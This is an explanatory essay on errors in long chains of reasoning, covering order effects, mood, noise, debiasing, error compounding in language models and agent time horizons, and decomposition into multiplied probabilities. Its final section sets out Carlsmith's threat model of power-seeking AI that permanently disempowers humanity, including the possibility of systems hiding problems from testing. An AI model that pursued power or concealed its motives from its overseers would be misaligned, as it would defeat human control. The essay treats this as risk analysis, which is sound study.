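Two people who read the same two essays in opposite orders have the same evidence. An *order effect* is any difference between their conclusions that comes only from the order. *Primacy* means that the earlier material has more influence on the conclusion, and *recency* means that the later material does.

An ideal Bayesian, who updates credences exactly by the rules of probability, has no order effects when the evidence is certain. Like the friends' messages about Anna's train, each essay multiplies the odds by a ratio, and the second essay's ratio is smaller if the two overlap. The combined effect is the same in either order. For any hypothesis H:

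P(A|H) × P(B|H and A) = P(A and B|H) = P(B|H) × P(A|H and B)

The same equality holds if H is false, so the combined ratio doesn't depend on which essay came first.

There is an apparent exception when the evidence itself is uncertain. Suppose Ben is trying to read a departure board across a crowded station to see whether Anna's train is late. He never becomes certain of what it says. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases:

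new P(H) = P(H|E) × q + P(H|not E) × (1 − q)

Here E is the claim that the train is late, q is Ben's credence in E after looking, and H is the claim that Anna misses her connection. H has a probability of 0.9 if the train is late and 0.1 if it is on time. Ben's credence in E starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after his first glimpse and falls to 0.4 after his second, so his final credence in H is 0.42. If he had reached 0.4 first and 0.7 second, it would have been 0.66.

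The two cases don't contain the same evidence, though. Ben's 0.4 already reflects his first glimpse, and the same second glimpse would have given a different number if it had come first. The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the input to the rule should be the strength of the new evidence, not the credence it leads to. Ben's first glimpse multiplied his odds by 7/3, and his second multiplied them by 2/7. Starting from even odds, he ends at odds of 2 to 3, a credence of 0.4, whichever glimpse comes first.

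The same precaution is useful for people who read essays about AI. The note "This essay doubled my odds on claim (2)" means the same thing wherever the essay came in the reading order, unlike "After this essay I was at 0.7", which also depends on what the person read before it.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described how people actually update in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person starts from their current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

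Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is how strongly a person believes a claim after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the latest piece seems to count for or against the claim. R is the reference point the person judges the evidence against, and wₖ is the weight they give the latest piece. When people ask only whether each piece counts for or against the claim, R is zero and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1.

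Order effects arise because the weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. The weight is αSₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in favour, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind. The main consequence, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, is that the same piece of contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one.

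Suppose α and β are both 1, and a new reader starts with 0.5 confidence in claim (4), that rivals cannot catch up within a year. One essay supports the claim with a strength of 0.5, and another opposes it just as strongly. If the reader sees the supporting essay first, their confidence moves to 0.75 and then 0.375, but if they see the opposing essay first, it moves to 0.25 and then 0.625. An ideal Bayesian who thought the essays equally strong would end at 0.5 in either order. If the other four claims keep their earlier numbers, the product for the AI chain is 0.22 when the supporting essay comes first and 0.36 when the opposing essay does.

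If two essays argue for the same side, their order doesn't matter. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 in favour, the reader ends at 0.8 in either order. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarises the model's predictions as strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected people who update after each item to show recency, giving more weight to later items. For people who give a single judgment at the end, they expected the effect to depend on the material. If it is short and simple, these people form an impression from the first items and make one adjustment for the rest. That adjustment tends to be too small, so the first items get more weight, which is primacy. If the material is complicated, they update step by step and show recency. Long series should push both groups towards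 primacy, because people adjust less as they go on.

Experiments have supported the prediction about mixed evidence fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the pieces of evidence conflicted, and a larger effect when they differed more in strength. Training participants in the task did not remove the effect. Experience may not help much either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, and received feedback on every trial, but the results still mostly followed the model. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, which also used a tactical task, found order effects even after people had correctly learned most of the relevant frequencies.

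Findings are less consistent for other kinds of judgment. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* notes that when people learn which events cause which, some studies have found recency, some primacy and some neither. The order of material in a long report probably affects readers' conclusions, in a direction that depends on how they read, so they will not necessarily overrate its ending.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

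In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers, who judge complicated arguments for a living, do better than other people. They gave pairs of moral dilemmas to several hundred professional philosophers, to other academics, and to people outside universities. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you can stop it by pushing someone in front of it.

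The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman later asked about general moral principles, the philosophers' answers also depended on the order in which they had seen the dilemmas. An order effect could enter a chain of reasoning this way, because a person who accepts a principle because of the order in which they saw some cases will then use it as a premise.

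A 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas, or that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less affected.

Moral dilemmas differ from evidence about AI because someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may feel obliged to be consistent when judging whether to divert the trolley, which isn't the same as giving recent evidence too much weight. The results still suggest that expertise and a few minutes of reflection aren't enough to prevent order effects.

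### Fear, anger and sad news

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how often people suffer various misfortunes. *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983) reports that the sad story raised the estimates for all the misfortunes. Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increases for risks similar to the one in the story, but they didn't find this. A story about a happy event lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

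This looks like an effect of mood because it doesn't depend on the topic. A report of someone dying of a disease is a little evidence about that disease, and it may remind readers of similar ones, but it is no evidence about unrelated accidents.

Different bad moods can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided risky choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. In this respect, angry people were more like happy people than fearful ones. The pattern appeared both in people with fearful or angry temperaments and in people in whom the experimenters had induced fear or anger. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to the feelings of uncertainty and powerlessness that accompany fear, and the feelings of certainty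 and control that accompany anger.

Lerner and other colleagues found the same contrast in a national sample of nearly 1,000 Americans after the attacks of September 2001. Prompting people to feel afraid raised their estimates of the risk of terrorism, and prompting anger lowered them. In *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. They found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and more cautious choices or higher estimates of risk. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The results varied a lot from study to study, and some came from comparing anxious people with others, which can't show that the fear caused the difference.

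Mood therefore probably has only a modest effect on any one number, but a modest effect on all five is enough to turn 0.41 into 0.55. If the experiments carry over to AI, a reader who is frightened of one company controlling the technology will tend to overrate the chain, while a reader who is furious with the AI companies may underrate it, even though both dislike its conclusion. A writer can also create a mood that favors the argument by opening with a vivid disaster before asking readers for any probabilities.

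### The same person on different days

*Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein discuss it in *Noise* (2021). It can be large even in professional work. When software developers estimated how long the same task would take on different days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.61.

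Mood, tiredness and whatever the person happens to remember at the time can all cause occasion noise. If a reader fills in all five numbers in the AI chain during one gloomy afternoon, that mood skews them all in the same direction. Doing one claim a day makes the errors closer to independent.

Noise and constant bias combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a reader's estimates of a claim's probability are 0.05 too high on average and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical error of one estimate is 0.11. If the days are independent, averaging estimates from four of them halves the standard deviation and brings the typical error down to 0.07. Averaging over more days reduces the error further, but never below 0.05, because the bias remains.

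Some people's views swing much more than this. They believe in fast AI progress while reading one writer and stop believing in it when they read the next. Anna Salamon gives advice for such people in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong. She argues that accurate beliefs come from collecting all the available evidence evenly over a long time, without giving extra weight to the argument you are currently considering. Such beliefs shouldn't swing back and forth, and you should never be able to predict which way they will move next.

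The second point follows from the formula that combined the AI chain with its fallback. A person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they could have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. If a reader is at 0.5 and sees a 0.8 chance that a book will raise their credence to 0.6, they must also allow a 0.2 chance that it will lower it to 0.1. A reader who is sure that the book will raise their credence has no reason to wait before raising it. Salamon therefore advises that if you know of books by supporters of some view, and reading them would predictably move you towards it, you should move already.

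One commenter objected that immersion in almost any subject, among people who all advocate it, would change his beliefs whether or not those people were right. This seems to be a real problem, because if the books would persuade him regardless of the truth, their persuasiveness is not evidence, and he should plan to resist them instead of changing his mind in advance. Another commenter replied that he had learned a great deal about Scientology without becoming any more inclined to join. A third pointed out that the second had learned it among Scientology's critics. The advice works best for a reader who considers how both sides' books would affect them and finds that the effects largely cancel.

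The squares of someone's changes in credence can also show whether their swings are too large. A Bayesian's successive changes are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, on average, to the variance of the final credence. That variance is at most P(H) × (1 − P(H)), where P(H) is the starting credence, so the limit is 0.25 for someone who starts at 0.5. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed this into a test of rational updating in 2021. For example, if a reader starts at 0.5, goes up to 0.7, down to 0.3 and back to 0.7, the squares are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. They total 0.36, which is above the limit on the average. One such run could be due to unlucky evidence, but a reader who does this on every topic is overreacting.

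Salamon suggests looking for the emotion behind the swings. Some people can't bear to disagree with whoever they are talking to, and others can't bear not knowing, so they grab one framework after another. She rejects the idea that it is safer not to think about such subjects. She compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong, but whose advice does no harm once you know his limitations. She admits in a footnote that studies suggest people can't discount advice this way, and says only that keeping track of when the friend has been right should help at least somewhat.

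### Which remedies work

Telling people to be fair does not reduce their bias very much. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the death-penalty studies again. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way. The second instruction reduced bias considerably more. It gives people a specific check to make, whereas most biased people already think they are being fair.

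A reader can apply the same question to claim (2), that AI systems doing most of the research would speed up progress several-fold. If a measurement shows that AI assistance hardly shortens a project, and the reader's first thought is that the project wasn't typical, they should ask whether they would have thought so if it had finished in half the time.

Trying to think of too many alternatives can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently. People asked for ten found the task hard, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely, and became more biased. Two or three serious objections may therefore work better than a long list.

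Good evidence also supports committing to standards in advance. In Ebersole's study, some participants had to say which research method they considered better before learning what each study had found. According to Tierney and colleagues, this eliminated participants' tendency to judge the methods by whether the results matched their beliefs. In the AI chain, a reader could write down what counts as a "large" lead before looking at how far ahead anyone is.

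Recording credences on several days reduces noise. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler estimated the size of this effect in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked, without warning, for a second guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. Averaging reduced the error by about 6% when the second guess came immediately and by about 16% when it came three weeks later. Even after three weeks, the gain was only about a third of the gain from averaging with another person's guess.

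Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) combined second guesses with considering the opposite. They told people to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and then answer again. Averaging these two answers improved accuracy more than averaging two ordinary guesses. The questions all had known answers, but nobody can yet score a guess about claim (5) in the same way.

A group can easily vary the reading order, but this is harder for one person, who can't unread the first essay. If half of a team reads the supporting essay on claim (4) first and the other half reads the opposing one first, the belief-adjustment model gives average credences of 0.375 and 0.625 on the earlier assumptions, and the overall average is 0.5. The gap between the halves also shows how much the order affected people's answers. Someone working alone can at least reread the essays in the opposite order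 a few weeks later and see whether their credence changes.

The experiments described here were about capital punishment, child care, job applicants, trolleys and airports, not AI, so their results may not apply to the five claims. People who have spent years on AI may have steadier views than students who have just read two pages about murder rates, although the philosophers' results are some reason to doubt this. A fairly easy way to find out would be to give people interested in AI the same two essays in a random order, ask for their credence in each of the five claims, and ask again a month later.

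## What language models show about errors in long reasoning

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can have one work through the same long argument a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which they can't do with a person. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can score each step, plant mistakes, and see what happens to the later steps.

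Most of these tests use problems whose answers can be checked, such as sums, logic puzzles and computer programs. Claim (5), that one developer's choices settle how AI is used, can't be checked this way. The tests can therefore show how errors build up in long reasoning, but not how often speculative arguments go wrong. A model's written reasoning, like a person's, may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

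### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this dooms such models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

This is the earlier rule for a chain of equal steps, with each token counted as a step. At an error rate of one per 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer is almost never right.

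The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The last assumption matters most. If a model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one token in 10,000 causes a lasting error, and the 10,000-token answer is right 37% of the time. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of the number of opportunities for error, because most of the risk probably comes from a few tokens, such as the digits of an intermediate result.

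Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten allows a chain about ten times as long, so an improvement that looks trivial on short tests can make much longer tasks possible.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

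The models became less accurate as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each turn only by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so an early mistake didn't make later answers count as wrong. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the record, the largest models were still almost perfect, while smaller ones had become somewhat worse. Even the largest models made more mistakes when the record contained them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that a program trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

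Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. With their "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. For models without a thinking mode, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their work only partly fixed the problem.

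Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assuming that any uncorrected error made the total wrong, GPT-5 made about one such error per 10,000 steps. So a model from 2025 could already do a long calculation with few uncorrected errors, at least when every step was easy. Addition is an easier test than most arguments, though, because a model can split the numbers into groups and add them in any order, while the steps of an argument usually have to come in sequence.

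Other tasks often show something closer to a constant error rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared how well three simple curves fit 10,664 attempts by nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was one where each extra step cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. In the other eight, success tended to stay almost perfect up to some length and then collapse. The collapse is more worrying for anyone judging long reasoning from short examples, because it can't be seen in them.

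### A half-life for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. The research organisation METR measures agents by their *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how an agent's chance of success depends on the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

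Toby Ord, a co-author of "Probing the Improbable", suggested a simple law behind these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T₅₀)

An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if each task were a series of subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

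The law predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR paper that Ord analysed, the ratio was 0.25, close enough given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5, later tested on METR's original set of tasks, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, whereas the law predicts 93 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives figures for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger set of tasks.

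| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger set | 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, if it never failed tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours | over 0.2 |

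The last row is a hypothetical case that METR calculated to test its own method, and it explains part of the gap. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, and the ratio depends only on the curve's steepness. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower everywhere, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one. That is why turning failures into successes *reduced* Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

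Other features of the method have a similar effect. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made all the curves too shallow, including the one used to estimate Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. Errors in the human times also tend to lower 80% horizons. According to METR, other reasonable curves can raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Applying both changes in full to Opus 4.5's figures would bring the ratio to 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. However, a single curve might not produce both changes, so the choice of curve may explain much of the gap but not all of it.

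### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A failure rate that is constant within each task can also produce a low ratio if it differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 minutes on a quarter of tasks and 500 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 292 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5. Failures on the hard quarter quickly reduce the average to 80%, but the other tasks keep it above 50% for hours.

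Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. When a system attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the system and the task's length.

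This variety makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. In the invented example, the agent has a 96% chance of success on a typical 27-minute task, but only 80% on one picked at random. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss allowed for varied difficulty and found that the 80% horizon differed by roughly a factor of ten depending on whether it was based on success on a typical task or average success across tasks. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the comments that the average is the right measure. Someone about to hand over an unfamiliar task needs to know the average.

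Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because agents that get through the early stages have understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall. The fitted rate fell for every model, and it fell even faster for people. Ord found this convincing and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Hamilton's curve fitted the data no better than METR's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon (the length of task a model completes 99% of the time) about one twentieth as long.

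Ord may have conceded too much. He warned in a footnote to his original paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves alone cannot distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that falls within each task. Any of METR's curves with a ratio of 0.25 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore evidence that tasks don't all share one constant rate, but each task could still have its own.

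Repeated attempts can help test whether the failure rate changes during a task, because two one-hour attempts involve the same total time at risk as one two-hour attempt. If the rate is constant within each task, a model should succeed at both one-hour attempts as often as it succeeds at a single two-hour task. If the rate falls as a task goes on, double successes should be rarer than single successes at two-hour tasks. Zhao found no evidence that they were. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, double successes were more common than they would be at a constant rate. On the larger set of tasks, nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

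The test assumes, among other things, that hard tasks are equally common at every length, which nobody can check from the data. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, although he checked the results himself. His negative finding is safer. Ord's original law is too simple, but the data do not show that agents get more reliable as they go.

Task length, measured by how long humans take, is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. Data on the longest tasks are also poor. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It added that warning in May 2026 along with its result for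 Claude Mythos Preview, so these data are least informative about the newest models.

### Judging each step only from sound premises

A step that follows perfectly from a false claim is hard to catch, because a checker who reads the whole argument may accept the false claim as a reason for what comes next. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, describe a method called ARES that tries to prevent this. It works as follows:

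1. Start with the given premises.
2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the next claim follows from the claims kept so far.
3. Keep the claim with that probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Score each claim by its average probability over all the runs.

One problem used to test ARES lists rules for deriving one symbol from another. The chain being checked derives SG with a rule that isn't on the list, then derives C6 from SG with a rule that is. A checker that accepts every earlier claim approves the second step. ARES gives the first step a score of zero and discards SG, so the second step also scores zero.

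This is almost the opposite of belief digitization. A claim that scores 0.9 is missing from a tenth of the runs, so doubt about it lowers the score of every claim that depends on it. If ARES were applied to the five claims about AI, with the earlier credences and no other support for any claim, it would keep claim (1) in about 900 of 1,000 runs and claim (5) in about 408.

A method's F1 score rises when it catches errors and falls when it raises false alarms. On synthetic logic puzzles with a missing rule, ARES had an F1 score of 90.3% using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The same model scored 62.8% when it read the whole chain at once. ARES stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40%.

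ARES had a much smaller advantage on more natural reasoning. On one collection of mathematical reasoning it scored 64.0%, against 64.3% for reading the whole chain. On another collection with long chains it scored 70.8%, against 69.9% for a method that accepted all the earlier claims. You et al. note that these collections contain few propagated errors and don't always label them, so they are a weak test of what ARES is for. Its average over all four collections was 72.1%. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, ARES lost to other methods on three of the four.

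The last result shows the main limitation of ARES, which is that it relies on judgments about single steps and can't correct bad ones. It also assumes the starting premises are true, so a chain built on a false premise can get a perfect score. The statistical guarantee in the title covers only how closely the average over a limited number of runs matches the average over all possible runs.

### Consistent and random errors

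In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same questions. They split the error into bias² (consistent error) and variance (variation between runs), as in the earlier formula for one person's estimates on different days.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *incoherence*. The reader in that example, with a bias of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, has an incoherence of 80%.

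*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions take longer, but the study reports that the pattern remained after allowing for difficulty. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones.

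This is consistent with the finding that thinking helped models add up long lists of numbers, because incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many, and can rise while the total falls. Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence jumped when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question, whereas giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence. An unusually long attempt may be a result of the model's trouble with the question rather than the cause of it.

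Combining several attempts reduced the random part of the error, as theory predicts. But Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among attempts only slightly increased how many numbers a model could add. Perhaps voting can't help much when very few of the attempts are right.

Hägele and colleagues see their results as some evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a large extrapolation from multiple-choice questions. The models they tested date from summer 2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones. The method also requires a known right answer, so it can't measure how consistently a model pursues a hidden goal.

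### What carries over to human argument

The lesson about correction is the easiest to apply to people because it rests on arithmetic. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of ten, but later finds nine out of ten of those mistakes, is left with errors in one step out of a hundred. How well they find mistakes therefore matters as much as how carefully they reason. But models that correct themselves usually have something to check against, such as a sum they can redo or a program they can run. Someone arguing about claim (4), that rivals cannot catch up within a year, can reread the argument but has no comparable way to check it.

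The effect of varied difficulty should carry over too. Suppose half of a writer's arguments have steps that are 99% reliable, and the other half have steps that are 80% reliable. About 51% of the writer's ten-step arguments will hold, because 90% of the better half hold and 11% of the worse half do. Calculating from the average step reliability of 89.5% would give 33% instead. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular argument, and it helps more to find out which kind of argument it is.

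Self-conditioning is less likely to work the same way in people. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, and a person has no tendency to continue a pattern of wrong sums. But people do get attached to their earlier conclusions, which can have a similar effect. The remedy that worked for models, removing the earlier answers from view, is easy for people to copy. A week later, someone can write claim (3) on a blank page and judge it without the paragraphs that led up to it.

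A reader can also easily apply the ARES procedure by hand, crossing out every claim they don't accept and checking whether each later claim still has any support. The scores don't carry over to informal arguments, because they come mostly from puzzles in which a step either follows from the rules or doesn't. In an informal argument, whether a large lead makes it hard for rivals to catch up is a matter of degree, and two careful readers may give it quite different probabilities.

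For a speculative argument, we can measure the random part of the error but not the consistent part until the outcome is known. If ten people worked through the five claims independently, the spread of their final credences would measure the random error without an answer key. Any bias they shared would not show up in the spread, and measuring it would require knowing how the future turned out.

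## Splitting a claim into stages and multiplying probabilities

*Decomposition* means splitting a claim into parts, judging each part, and combining the judgments. Multiplying the five credences in the AI argument to get 0.41 was an example. Forecasters like the method because the parts often look more manageable than the whole. For example, someone can research how quickly rivals in an industry usually catch up, but it is hard to know where to start when asked who will control AI.

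If the parts are stages on the way to an event, the full procedure is:

1. Name the stages.
2. Judge the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.
3. Multiply these probabilities.
4. Add the probability that the event happens some other way, without going through every stage.

For the AI chain, the fourth step added 0.12, bringing the total to 0.53. Most disagreements about decomposition are about how well people can do the second and fourth steps.

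### Estimates with and without splitting

Decomposition, or splitting a problem into parts, lets people use partial knowledge. For example, most people don't know how many copies a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell, but they would guess more than 1,000 and fewer than 100 million. In a 1975 study, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, J. Scott Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 people either a whole problem or the same problem in parts. People did better with the parts, especially on problems they knew little about.

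The benefit depended on the problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested 280 people on ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, and others guessed components that the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the typical factor by which the answers were wrong, where 1 is perfect and 2 means twice or half the true figure.

| Quantity | Direct guess | From components |
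|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
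| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. It did worst on Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed about each component as much as they did about the total, so the components were no easier to estimate.

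MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and that errors in the parts should not all run in the same direction. Errors that do, such as a bias shared by all five AI credences, compound. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

These experiments tested estimates of quantities, and the largest gains came when people no longer had to imagine enormous numbers. A claim with a probability of around 0.4 doesn't pose that difficulty, though a one-in-a-million risk might. The two conditions seem more likely to carry over to probabilities, but arguments about AI often don't meet them. Claim (4), that rivals cannot catch up within a year, isn't obviously easier to judge than the conclusion, and someone who is optimistic about one claim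 is often optimistic about the next.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used decomposition to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them. His premises, each with a credence that assumes the earlier ones, are roughly:

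1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
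6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The running product falls from 0.65 to 0.52, 0.21, 0.14, 0.054 and 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

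He found premise 3 particularly hard to judge. Developers don't directly control what their systems aim for, but ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and a system would need quite specific motives to hide them. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control.

Adding 0.10 to each of the first five credences gives 12%, and subtracting 0.10 from each gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

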